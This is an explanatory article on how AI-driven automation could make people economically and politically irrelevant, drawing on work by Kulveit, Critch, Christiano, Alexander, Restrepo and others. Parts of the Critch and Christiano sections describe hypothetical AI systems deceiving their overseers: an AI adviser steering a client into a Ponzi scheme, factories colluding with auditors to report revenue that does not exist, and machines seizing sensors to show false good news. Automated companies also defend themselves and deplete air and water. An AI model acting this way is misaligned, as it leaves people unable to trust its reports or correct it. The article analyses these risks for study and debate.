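# Human irrelevance in AI-optimised outcomes: what happens when efficiency no longer requires people

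## What it means for people to become unnecessary to a system

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), human irrelevance means that removing people from a system, or ignoring what they want, would not reduce what the system achieves by its own measure. The system can be a company that pursues profit, a state that pursues security, or a whole economy judged by its output. Such systems have so far done badly without people because they needed workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Some researchers on AI risk argue that capable machines could fill those roles one after another, and that companies, states and economies might then stop serving people, even without a hostile machine, a malicious owner or anyone deciding that they should.

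### Useful people and valued people

Philosophers distinguish instrumental value, which something has if it helps to bring about something else, from final value, which it has if it matters for its own sake. A person can have both. A hospital manager may need a nurse to keep the ward open and may also care how the nurse's life goes. When the nurse retires, she is no longer useful to the ward, so anything the manager still does for her must be for another reason.

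Much of what looks like care for people in large social systems depends on their usefulness. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) illustrates this with a cup of coffee. A customer in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas, mostly out of self-interest, keep a long supply chain running. She gets the coffee because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody finds her work useful. Similarly, states that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, whatever their officials felt about the public.

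Natural selection offers a parallel from outside politics. It favours traits that help animals reproduce, regardless of how those traits affect the animals' welfare. But pain helps an animal avoid injury, and the pleasure of eating helps keep it fed, so selection produces a fair amount of welfare as a by-product.

People may still have been valued for their own sake. Concern for people and the need for their work have mostly favoured the same treatment, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A state that educates its children looks the same whether it wants productive taxpayers or happy citizens. The two motives can be distinguished only by looking at how people are treated when they become less useful.

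### A plan with 100 units of energy

A small calculation shows how people can drop out of a plan. Take a system with 100 units of energy and one goal, to make as many goods as possible. One unit can support a person, who makes 2 goods, or run a machine, which makes 5. If *h* units go to people and the rest go to machines, the output is

2*h* + 5(100 − *h*) = 500 − 3*h*.

Each person in the plan lowers output by 3 goods, so the best plan gives people nothing and makes 500 goods. Keeping 20 people reduces output to 440. People are productive, since each turns a unit of energy into 2 goods, but they lose their place because the same unit makes more goods elsewhere. The formula has no term for dislike of people or for their interests.

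Those interests can enter the plan in three ways, one of which is as a means. Suppose a machine runs only while a person watches it, and one person can watch four machines. The system can no longer run 100 machines, and the best it can do is 20 people and 80 machines, for 440 goods. In the earlier example, this same plan produced 60 fewer goods than the optimum. Without the people, output would now be zero. People are then *instrumentally necessary*, meaning the system cannot reach its goal as well without their work, consent or participation. This gives them strong protection that doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill, but it lasts only until someone builds a machine that runs unwatched.

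Human interests can also be part of the goal. Suppose the system values each person it supports, up to 20, at 4 goods. Keeping all 20 now scores 440 + 80 = 520, more than the 500 without them, so they stay. But this weight protects people only while supporting each one reduces output by less than 4 goods. If machines improve enough to make 10 goods from a unit of energy, supporting each person reduces output by 8 goods, and the plan without people scores 1,000, against 920 for keeping them. A heavier weight would protect people for longer, but whoever sets it has to guess how good the machines will get.

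The remaining way is a constraint that every acceptable plan must support at least 20 people. The system then maximises output with the energy that is left. Better machines do not displace the 20 people, but they increase the output given up to support them from 60 goods to 160.

| How people enter the plan | Machine makes 5 goods per unit | Machine makes 10 goods per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 people, 500 goods | 0 people, 1,000 goods |
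| As a means (one person must watch every four machines) | 20 people, 440 goods | 20 people, 840 goods |
| As part of the goal (each of up to 20 people counts as 4 goods) | 20 people, 440 goods | 0 people, 1,000 goods |
| As a constraint (at least 20 people) | 20 people, 440 goods | 20 people, 840 goods |

In the middle column, the last three rows are identical. An observer who saw only the 20 people and the 440 goods could not tell which arrangement was protecting the people, and the difference matters a great deal once machines improve or stop needing supervision. The constraint looks safest in the table only because the table takes the rule as given. In practice someone has to enforce it, and the incentive to evade it grows with the value it sacrifices, as Kulveit and colleagues argue about legal limits on AI.

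The example is crude because it has only one planner and one scarce resource, and it leaves out trade, which can keep people in work even when machines do every job better.

### Explicit and implicit alignment

*Alignment* usually describes an AI system that does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to markets, states and cultures, and distinguish two sources of it. *Explicit alignment* comes from people deliberately steering a system, such as by voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. *Implicit alignment* comes from a system's dependence on people's labour and thought, which leads it to serve them. For example, a government might keep clinics open because sick workers pay little tax, and it would have that reason even if it never held an election.

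The explicit tools get some of their power from the implicit ones. In the energy example, if the machines need people to watch them, a strike by the 20 people cuts output from 440 goods to zero. If only a rule protects their jobs, the machines keep running during a strike and output falls by just 40 goods. Replacing the strikers with machines would then raise output to 500, so the owner might welcome a strike as an excuse to drop the rule.

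Voting is a harder case because a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. This is probably the best reason to think that people could keep control of a state that no longer needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues counter that an election result depends on human participation. Officials have to carry it out, most people have to obey the law without being forced, and soldiers and police can refuse orders to ignore the result. Automation could replace much of this participation. Their argument explains how a vote might lose its force, but it doesn't establish that voters would do nothing while this happened.

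Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual decline include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline, such as organised resistance and open social conflict. People also respond to what they expect, so a backlash could begin well before the machines arrive. If he is right, much depends on timing, because votes and strikes work best while employers and governments still need the people voting and striking. Kulveit and colleagues argue that implicit alignment is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it, which is one reason people might act too late. Their own case is limited for the same reason, since nobody has seen what follows the loss of implicit alignment.

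### Losing influence and being made worse off

*Disempowerment* means losing the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, whether or not welfare falls. *Harm* means death or a fall in a person's welfare, such as their health, security or income. The 20 people whom only a rule protects have been disempowered but not, so far, harmed. They may live comfortably, but almost nothing they do or refuse to do affects the plan.

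Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction much earlier, in *Existential Risks* (2002), when he considered "hobbyists", his name for agents who spend some of their resources on things they enjoy that produce little. More single-minded competitors might outcompete hobbyists relatively, so that their share of all resources dwindles, or absolutely, so that their holdings shrink until they die out.

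The energy figures can illustrate the relative kind. Suppose two systems of equal size reinvest their goods, so that each one's energy grows in proportion to its output. One always reserves a fifth of its energy for people and makes 440 goods from every 100 units of energy, while the other reserves nothing and makes 500. After ten rounds, the first is about 28% of the size of the second (440/500 = 0.88, raised to the tenth power). The first system's people may still be richer than ever, provided the larger system does not interfere with them.

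Bostrom thought that this proviso required almost perfect enforcement of property rights. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a route to absolute disempowerment without theft, in which automated businesses bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until ordinary people cannot afford necessities. Secure property rights help people who own land or shares, but do little for someone whose only asset was the ability to work.

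People who take the subject seriously disagree about whether powerlessness amid plenty would be bad in itself. In *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours lists the problem among those that deserve more work, but grants that some versions could look like a utopia run by benevolent machines. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe distinct from extinction and the collapse of civilisation, and one that could arrive alongside material prosperity. However, they do not count handing decisions to machines as permanent disempowerment while people can still take those decisions back.

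### What sets the problem apart

In the energy example, the machines do what their owner asks, and the plan still leaves people out. This is why Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AI systems is not enough. Building AI that does what its owners ask is the natural remedy for a more familiar fear, that a system will seize power by working against its makers, perhaps after a period of deception, and gain an advantage they cannot reverse. The two dangers can also occur together. In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Christiano (2019) imagines a society that has automated its bureaucracy and armed forces, where military leaders one day issue an order and find that it has no effect. A society that had stopped depending on human officials and soldiers would have fewer alternatives if its machines did turn against it.

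People can become unnecessary to a system without anyone intending to harm or weaken them. A manager who replaces staff with cheaper software wants lower costs and may be sorry to see the staff go. Deliberate misuse, by contrast, involves someone who intends harm, such as a person who uses AI to mount a cyberattack or design a biological weapon. The distinction is less clear when a ruler automates the police so that no officer can refuse an order, because he intends to weaken the public even if he doesn't mean to injure them.

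Ordinary unemployment differs from irrelevance because it leaves people necessary to the wider system. When machines took over weaving and routine arithmetic, workers could move to tasks that machines could not do. Irrelevance would mean that no such tasks were left. People can also be irrelevant while employed. A company director who signs whatever the software recommends has a salary and a title, but the company would run just as well without the signature.

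### Where the idea came from

The idea developed over roughly two decades. In 2002 Bostrom used the term "whimpers" for futures in which civilisation carries on but gradually and irrevocably loses what people value, and he suggested competition that rewards productivity over everything else as one possible cause. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) described an extreme case, a society of economic marvels that contains no conscious beings, "a Disneyland with no children". The blogger Alexander (2016), in *Ascended Economy?*, applied the idea to a single battery company that replaces its inventor, workers, chief executive and investors one at a time, each time for a sound commercial reason. He doubted that the real future would look like this, partly because human customers and shareholders should remain at the end of every chain. Christiano argued that trial and error by machines favours goals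 that are easy to measure, such as reported satisfaction, so people could grow richer for a while as they lost control of where society was heading. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, described a "production web" of automated companies that supply one another and can run without human input, with no single person or machine to blame for the result. Kulveit and colleagues then combined these ideas, arguing that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state together, with each loss making the others harder to reverse.

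## Companies that trade mainly with one another

Many companies trade only with other companies. A steelworks buys ore from a mine and sells plate to a shipyard, and it depends on the public only because somebody eventually buys a ferry ticket or collects a dividend. Alexander and Critch both asked whether automated companies could keep trading with one another once no people were buying the final products or collecting the dividends.

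### The ascended economy

*Ascended Economy?* describes a hypothetical battery company whose people each have their own purposes. The inventor believes that technology improves lives, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. The customer is a mother who buys an electric car to drive her child to soccer practice. Once machines have replaced the staff and the investors, the company no longer needs her either, because its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between factories. If this happened everywhere, the economy would still open mines and build roads, and official figures would still show healthy growth. Alexander called this an "ascended economy", one that has gradually lost all connection to human control.

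For that to last, the companies' purchases have to form a loop. In Alexander's smallest example, one company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. Suppose a robot contains 10 tonnes of steel and brings in 15 tonnes before it wears out. A hundred robots then yield enough steel for 150, and after ten rounds there are more than 5,700, although no person has bought anything. Small loops of this kind have happened by accident, as when two pricing algorithms pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million.

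Alexander doubted this scenario because of how companies start. The first companies had to sell to people because there were no other buyers. The next could sell to those companies, and so on, but nobody along the way has a reason to finance a group of companies that sell only to one another. Ownership works the same way. A fund may own another fund, but the original money came from a person. A philanthropist could set up a machine-run charity devoted only to mathematics, but if it held 0.1% of the money, it would direct only about 0.1% of the economy.

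The remaining possibility is gradual error, where each of a hundred layers of companies between a mine and the nearest human customer serves the next slightly inaccurately. If each layer preserved 99% of the original purpose, the hundredth would preserve 37%. Alexander's real-world example is a plan for floating platforms halfway between New York and London, where traders could profit from the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. He wasn't sure whose needs that served, but the traders would presumably keep the profits, so people can still make money from a company whose activity has become very strange.

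### Who owns the ore

The economist Robert Murphy replied to Alexander within a month in *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), published by FEE, a free-market foundation. His main objection was that the steel and robot companies need iron ore, so it matters who owns the mine. If people own it, the robots cannot multiply until the owners agree to sell. If nobody owns it, the problem resembles overgrazing on public land, and Murphy's remedy is to assign property rights, including in outer space if necessary.

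He also argued that the loop could not make money, because a robot that always exchanges for the same amount of steel earns no return. This is true of a one-for-one exchange, but a loop that yields 15 tonnes for every 10 put in is very profitable. The point about ownership still holds, because the robots must pay for their ore, and a mine owner with no use for robots will want something else. The loop therefore has to produce something that a person values.

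This argument rests on a general account of prices. Vineyards are expensive because people will pay for wine, which lets bottlers pay growers and growers pay landlords. Murphy concluded that every business, whether a person or an algorithm runs it, has to pass the test of profit and loss, which ties it to what its customers value.

But markets weight those values by spending. Suppose a field could grow food for families who can together pay $2,000 a year, or hold solar panels for a data centre whose owner offers $5,000. The data centre's owner gets the field, even if the families need the food far more than the owner needs the power. Someone with no money has no effect on the result. Murphy preferred the word "customers" to "consumers" because charities and churches buy things too. By the same reasoning, a machine-run company with a bank balance is a customer, and its orders raise prices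 as much as a person's do.

In *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords*, Murphy (2016) returned to the matter with readers of his blog, one of whom asked why efficient robots could not lawfully earn enough to buy all the land and materials they needed. Murphy replied that robots, being property, would not become owners by accident. Somebody would have to programme them to stop taking orders, and that person would be acting on a preference. This is a good answer to the fear of an accidental loop, but people can refuse to sell resources such as mines only while they still own them.

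Delaware may create a legal form for companies run by AI. In a 2026 commentary for Fortune, Delaware's secretary of state and the chief executive of the AI company Norm Ai proposed an "artificial intelligence company" whose daily affairs an AI agent would manage. The Next Web reports in *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* that, within a supervised pilot scheme, such a company could hold and sell property and go to court in its own name. According to The Innovation Attorney's *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, a single human or corporate member would own each company, though if that member were a corporation, the nearest person could be several companies removed. Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to receive a bill in 2027.

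### From office software to the loss of air

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a production web that can form without anyone deciding to free machines from human control. The story begins when a new algorithm makes it possible to sell "management assistants", office software that studies a company's cash flow, working methods and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that don't adopt it lose business, so it spreads to nearly every industry and in some cases replaces the chief executive.

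Automated companies can negotiate with each other faster than people can, and they begin to trade heavily among themselves. The trade starts in materials, property, construction and utilities. Manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything then join, and the companies can run without outside supplies. One company develops an engineering assistant that can also improve the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

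Up to this point the public does well, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave auditors without a paper trail. Even the directors cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Consumers are clearly benefiting, so competition law, which judges companies largely by that standard, offers little help.

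By the time people agree that the companies' goals threaten them, the factories are well defended and everyone relies on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anybody. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, none of which is critical to the machines, until people cannot survive.

Critch only briefly explains the companies' goals. Each company loosely aims to maximise production in its industry, but its true objective is a large, opaque network of parameters, which training shaped to produce good business results in the early years. So nobody chose the goal that ends up governing the company. Christiano later focused on this part of the story.

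### Three versions with the same ending

Critch calls a process a "robust agent-agnostic process" if it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. A walker who gets distracted catches up, and the group still arrives if someone else takes the lead. Stopping one person from going may be harder than changing the whole group's mind.

He tells the production web story in several versions to make the same point about economies. In version 1a, the one above, software replaces managers first. In version 1b it replaces engineers first, and one company later builds software to do the managing. In version 1c software again replaces managers first, but banks and governments act differently. Some banks automate themselves and keep the companies as clients, and regulators require the companies to report regularly on how their spending benefits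 society. Some countries then ask for less, attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. When citizens call for the companies to be shut down, their governments see no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and the people who rely on them. All three versions end with the same loss of land, water and air.

Critch attributes this to competition, which acts as a control loop. Whichever job or institution is slowest at the time loses out to a faster way of producing. Repairing or closing one company would then achieve little, because another would take its place. He recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as making individual systems safer.

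The three versions illustrate the idea but are weak evidence for it. Critch wrote every ending himself, and few people would expect the order in which managers and engineers lose their jobs to decide humanity's fate. A more informative variation would include something that could plausibly stop the process, such as a treaty that holds or a board that can still recall its software. Version 1c comes closest, because its regulators at least try to stop it. One later reviewer, who admired the post, doubted its assumption that firms always make the most efficient change. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can object.

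### Why would a loyal company abandon its owners?

In the discussion that followed, Christiano accepted that competition would push companies to automate and asked what would happen to the money they made. He argued that a company aligned with its shareholders would also automate fully, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could, then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. He asked when such a company would start using the proceeds against them. If food and oxygen became scarce, an aligned company should work as hard to secure them as it does to secure electricity. If its automated chief executive saw a disaster coming, it should explain this to the board.

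Critch replied that companies would drop those meetings first. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets regularly with its board, and the directors correct its decisions. They come to find the meetings slow and bureaucratic and tell it to act without consulting them. It warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to carry on. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to agree, and Critch noted that antitrust law makes agreement harder. He sees this as a failure of bargaining, in which each board gets roughly what it asked for but all of them dislike the result.

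Christiano thought this described misaligned software. He regards it as a clear case of misalignment when a system keeps its owner satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what she really wants, or when it takes her property and won't return it on request. He had told a similar story in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), in which automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. People can no longer follow what the machines are doing, and judge them by results such as account balances and the absence of bad news. An AI adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People respond with more sensors and heavier penalties, which works until the machines seize the sensors and make them show good news for ever.

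Christiano calls that story an alignment failure because each machine in it seeks outcomes that people will judge to be good afterwards. But competition matters there too. For some time people could still shut the whole system down, but no country does so because it would lose its military standing by acting alone. Their diagnoses are therefore closer than their argument suggests. Critch eventually described the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, and Christiano replied that they were broadly in agreement. They still disagreed about what researchers should do, with Christiano putting more weight on making individual systems do what their owners want, and Critch on helping companies and states reach agreements.

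Christiano's question is hardest to answer at the end of the story. Cancelled meetings could explain how directors lose track of a company, but they don't explain why a loyal system would let the shareholders suffocate. The system could follow a standing instruction to keep them alive even if no meetings took place. Critch's account is more convincing about the earlier stages, partly because a company's share price can rise while its shareholders suffer. Another participant gave the example of a company that increases its value by doing things that poison its owners. Software told to raise the share price could cause this harm while following its instructions.

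Christiano's argument also leaves out people who own no shares. A company that served its shareholders perfectly would have no reason of its own to look after them.

Another objection was that the leaders of the major powers could strike a deal, because there are few of them and, if their AI advisers were honest, they would learn that competition was about to kill them along with everyone else. Critch was less confident. His personal estimate of the chance that two or more cultures would race each other into human extinction this century was 10% or more, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single power. He said both estimates had fallen over the previous three years.

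### Whether small errors multiply

Critch also objected to calling a system simply "aligned" or "misaligned". He pointed out that a number very close to 1 can behave quite differently from 1. Raised to any power, 1 is still 1, but 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is practically zero. Similarly, a million tiny departures from what people want could add up to a complete departure.

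Whether small errors multiply depends on how the systems are connected. They multiply along a chain in which each of a million systems takes its goal from the one before and preserves 99.99% of it. If a million companies instead each serve their own owners with 99.99% accuracy, together they lose one part in 10,000, the same proportion as a single company. The multiplication also applies to independent decisions that each carry a small risk of irreversible disaster. If each of a million such decisions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending the world, the chance of surviving them all is practically nil. Controlling weapons might involve decisions like these, but setting the price of cement generally does not.

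Even in a chain, the result assumes that nobody ever corrects the errors. If owners restored the original goal after every hundred steps, the loss would never reach 1%. Critch's case therefore depends more on his story about the cancelled check-ins than on the exponent.

### How fast reinvestment shifts wealth

Like Bostrom, Critch worried that organisations that only accumulate resources would outgrow those that spend some on human purposes. Suppose that machine-run funds answering to nobody own 1% of all wealth, earn 10% a year and reinvest everything. Human owners hold the other 99%, and their wealth grows by 7% a year after spending. The funds start with 1/99 of what people own, and that ratio rises by a factor of 1.10/1.07 each year. They hold half of all wealth after *t* years, when

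(1.10/1.07)^*t* = 99, so *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.07) ≈ 166 years.

If AI speeds up growth so that the funds grow by 30% a year and people's wealth by 20%, the funds would reach half of total wealth in about 57 years. At the slower rates, Alexander's mathematics charity would need about 250 years to get from 0.1% to half. A lack of money limits a machine-run organisation at first, but may not do so permanently.

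People in this example become enormously rich. After 166 years they own about 75,000 times as much as at the start, so their disempowerment is only relative. The cause of the slower growth also matters. If people earn the same 10% as the funds and spend the other three points, their spending has to rise 75,000-fold as well. Suppose instead that they keep spending at its first-year level. Starting with 99 units of wealth and spending 2.97 a year, they have

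29.7 + 69.3 × 1.1^*t*

units after *t* years, while the funds have 1.1^*t*. The funds' share rises from 1% to about 1.4% and stays there.

This supports Christiano's reply that preserving human values reduces efficiency very little. He imagined an economy where the average saver puts away 99% of income and one person puts away 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the 95% saver's share would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income saved, the loss is only about a third. He also cited an argument about settling space. A civilisation that wanted good lives could spread as fast as one that wanted only to spread, and turn to welfare once it arrived. Carrying the extra instructions might slow its probes by one part in a trillion.

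Critch agreed that supporting people would cost almost nothing in the long run. He was worried about the early years, when companies and countries that ignored human values might pull ahead before anyone reacted. Others would then invest in them or copy them to keep up, which would make them stronger still. Christiano asked why they would pull ahead in the first place. Critch suggested that systems with the same simple goal, such as production, would cooperate more easily. Christiano pointed out that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals to increase world output would do worse than one that sold them.

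Critch's claim about reinvestment probably holds only if human owners earn lower returns, however much they spend. If supervision by people held their returns at 7% while unsupervised funds earned 10%, the funds would own half of everything after 166 years even if people spent nothing. People could match the funds by giving up supervision too, but then they would have to trust the machines to return the money. A yearly tax of about 2.7% on the funds' assets would also cancel their advantage, unless they could move to a country that didn't collect it. Christiano thought that low-tax countries would gain an advantage only very slowly, and that people were much more likely to lose their property in a war.

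## Working horses, and wages when machines can do every job

The mine owner in Murphy's argument can refuse to sell ore, but most people have little to sell except their work. When economists ask what that work would be worth once machines could do all of it, they often start with the example of working horses.

### From 26 million horses to 3 million

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell 88%, from about 26.5 million in 1915 to 3.1 million in 1960. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) adapted these figures from a 1969 work by Ensminger. The peak comes slightly later in other counts. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a government study, gave almost 26 million for 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million for 1958.

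Until then, horses had stayed in demand despite new inventions. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses per person in England, and later in the United States, held steady or rose over the 600 years before 1900. Railways replaced the stagecoach, but growing cities needed horses to pull carriages and omnibuses. Tractors, however, did the horses' farm work for less money. Csorba cited a 1943 study in the South in which tractors cut the operating cost of some field work by up to half. By 1956 about a third of farms still worked horses or mules, and two-thirds of those farms used them on fewer than ten days a year. The animals could still pull a plough as well as before, but their work no longer justified the cost of keeping them.

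From 1948 to 1958, the number of horses and mules slaughtered in federally inspected plants, mostly for dog and cat food, was about 40% of the number that disappeared from farms. The horse population later recovered because people liked riding. A survey of owners estimated it at 9.2 million in 2003, although the earlier counts used different methods.

### Where the comparison with workers fails

In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief (1983) predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production, as horses had lost theirs on farms. His reason, given a year earlier in a passage that appears in *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), was that older machines had replaced human muscle, but computers were beginning to do mental work, in offices as well as factories.

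Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015), in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, replied that people differ from horses in ways that matter even if their labour loses its value. People own property, including all the shares in the companies that would own the machines, and they can vote and revolt. *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016) recounts Leontief's earlier joke that if horses could vote, they might have won an appropriation from Congress.

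Unlike horses, people can own wealth and vote, but these differences protect some people much better than others. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite an estimate that the poorest half of any population generally owns little more than 5% of its wealth. Voters could tax the owners of machines and share the proceeds, but only while their votes still influence the government.

Unlike horses, people are also consumers, but this helps workers less than it seems to, because most people depend on wages for the money they spend. More spending also doesn't necessarily create more jobs. Demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century, but that growth didn't keep horses in work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee put more weight on the fact that people often want other people to serve, teach or entertain them.

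Horses also differ from human workers because owners decided how many horses to breed, so the number of horses fell when demand for them did. Employers don't control how many people are born, so if demand for human work collapsed, it would affect pay first.

### Work for everyone, at some price

The usual reply to Leontief is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Whether they gain depends on how much of one thing each party gives up to make another.

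Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or 20 lesson plans in an hour, while a teacher can write one report or one lesson plan. The machine is far better at both, but it gives up five reports for each lesson plan it writes, while the teacher gives up only one. Both sides gain if she writes a lesson plan and trades it for three reports. She ends the hour with three reports instead of one, and the machine's owner gives up three reports for the lesson plan instead of five.

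The owner will never pay more than five, because at that price he might as well use the machine. An eight-hour day earns the teacher at most 40 reports. If her food and rent cost the equivalent of 60, she cannot live on her pay, even though trade has made her up to five times richer than she would be working alone. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* similarly noted that guaranteed work might not pay enough to eat. *On comparative advantage and AGI* also finds no economic law that keeps wages above a given threshold.

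The ceiling on her pay also moves. Suppose the compute that replaces an hour of her work costs $20, and this cost halves every year. After *t* years an employer will pay her at most

20 / 2^*t* dollars an hour.

This falls below $2 after about 3.3 years, when 2^*t* passes 10. After ten years it is 20/1,024 dollars, or about 2 cents. She can keep her job by accepting less, but each halving of her pay lets her keep it for only one more year. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, similarly expected general wage cuts to delay labour-saving machines only temporarily.

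A worker paid 2 cents an hour is not necessarily destitute, because what her wage buys depends on prices. If everything she buys has also become a thousand times cheaper, 2 cents buys what $20 used to.

### Restrepo: steady wages, vanishing share

In *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Restrepo (2025) worked out where wages would settle under two main assumptions. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, by which he means that some finite amount of compute can do any kind of work. This includes physical work, through computer-controlled machines, and even therapy, where he supposes that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. The second is that the total supply of compute grows without limit. He also assumes that markets are competitive, so workers and computers each earn what they add to output.

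He then divided work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work is essential to growth, meaning that output cannot keep rising unless the economy does more of this work or the work's value rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, delivering goods and keeping order. The amount of *supplementary* work can stay fixed while everything else expands, without that work becoming extremely expensive. He suggested crafts, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics as examples.

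Restrepo proved that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, although people may continue to do some of it alongside them. This holds even though comparative advantage might seem to suggest leaving some essential jobs entirely to people. Suppose machines produced all the energy and people made all the deliveries. Energy could grow a thousandfold while deliveries stayed limited by the number of drivers, so most of the extra energy would have no use. It would be better to put some of the compute into deliveries.

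Once that has happened, a worker is worth the compute she saves. If all work is bottleneck work and workers are alike, output is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *cH*),

where *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* the number of workers, *c* the compute needed to replace one worker, and *A* the output from each unit of compute. The wage is *Ac*. People who do supplementary work that machines have left alone earn less than this, since otherwise it would pay to automate them too.

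Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each producing as much as 10 units of compute, and each unit makes one good. With 1,000 units of compute, the economy makes 2,000 goods, and workers earn 10 goods each, which together is half the total. With 99,000 units, it makes 100,000 goods. Workers still earn 10 goods each, but their share of income has dropped to 1%. As compute grows, the labour share approaches zero while wages stay the same.

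The chapter takes its title from this shrinking share. If half of the workers in the second economy stopped working, output would fall by 0.5%. That is very close to human irrelevance, although each worker still adds something. By Restrepo's own figures, the real economy is far from that point. He put the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second. Even at his lowest figure for a human brain, 10¹⁵, the combined capacity of 8 billion people is about 8,000 times that.

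More encouragingly, Restrepo proved that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as they did before. Suppose some of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as before. If they could produce more there than they earned outside, a competitive economy would already have arranged things that way. So they must earn at least as much outside as they could produce in the zone. Wages can even grow. When Restrepo let machines do scientific research, better technology raised the output of both people and computers, although the labour share still went to zero.

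The guarantee covers only the total, so individuals can lose heavily. A worker with a rare skill may earn a large premium until a machine can do the last of her tasks, and then suddenly lose it. Restrepo expected a smoother transition if a shortage of compute limited automation, and sudden losses if compute was plentiful and each new algorithm spread immediately.

### Korinek and Suh: a collapse before the end

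Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, found that wages could rise and then collapse while people still had tasks that no machine could do. They split work into very small tasks and ranked them by the compute each requires. As technology improves, machines can do more of them. The tasks complement one another, so output depends on all of them.

Automation then affects wages in two ways. It raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks. Labour stays scarce only while

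*K*/*L* > *Φ*/(1 − *Φ*),

where *K* is the stock of machines and other capital, *L* the supply of labour, and *Φ* the share of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the scarcity ends when *Φ* reaches 10/11, or about 91%. In one of their illustrations, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before the 91% mark. More capital would delay the drop, so they describe a race between automation and investment.

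They simulated four versions of this race.

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A shrinking share that never reaches zero | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

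These collapses are consistent with Restrepo's guarantee because the two papers use different starting points. Restrepo compared the AGI economy with one that has no compute. Korinek and Suh began with an economy in which machines already do about 61% of tasks and workers benefit from using them. Their equations give a starting wage of about 1.40 units of output, which falls to 0.50 after full automation, a loss of 64%. The wage in their model is also 0.50 when machines do nothing. Workers therefore end up no worse off than if machines had never existed, but they would still have to pay any mortgage based on the earlier wage.

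Output still rises sharply in the AGI scenarios. Nobody in the model goes hungry, because a single representative household receives both the wages and the income from capital. In a real country, the same collapse in wages would hurt people who own no capital, while those who do could grow very rich.

### When land and energy run short

Restrepo acknowledged that his guarantee can fail if the economy needs some other scarce resource. Workers in the zone without AI would need land, for example, and would have to outbid those who want it for machines. Even then, he argued, the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would rise. But the increase could all go to landowners.

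Scarce resources also change business as usual, Korinek and Suh's most optimistic scenario. When they gave a fixed resource such as minerals a 10% share of output and kept the other assumptions the same, wages peaked after about 10 years and labour stopped being scarce after 25, even though there were always some tasks that machines could not do.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, warned of a "Malthusian destiny", a reference to Thomas Malthus, who feared that population would outgrow the food supply. They considered a future in which machines can fully replace labour, and land limits growth. If other inputs are poor substitutes for land, landowners receive a growing share of income. They also considered AI systems that pursue their own goals and accumulate resources to achieve them.

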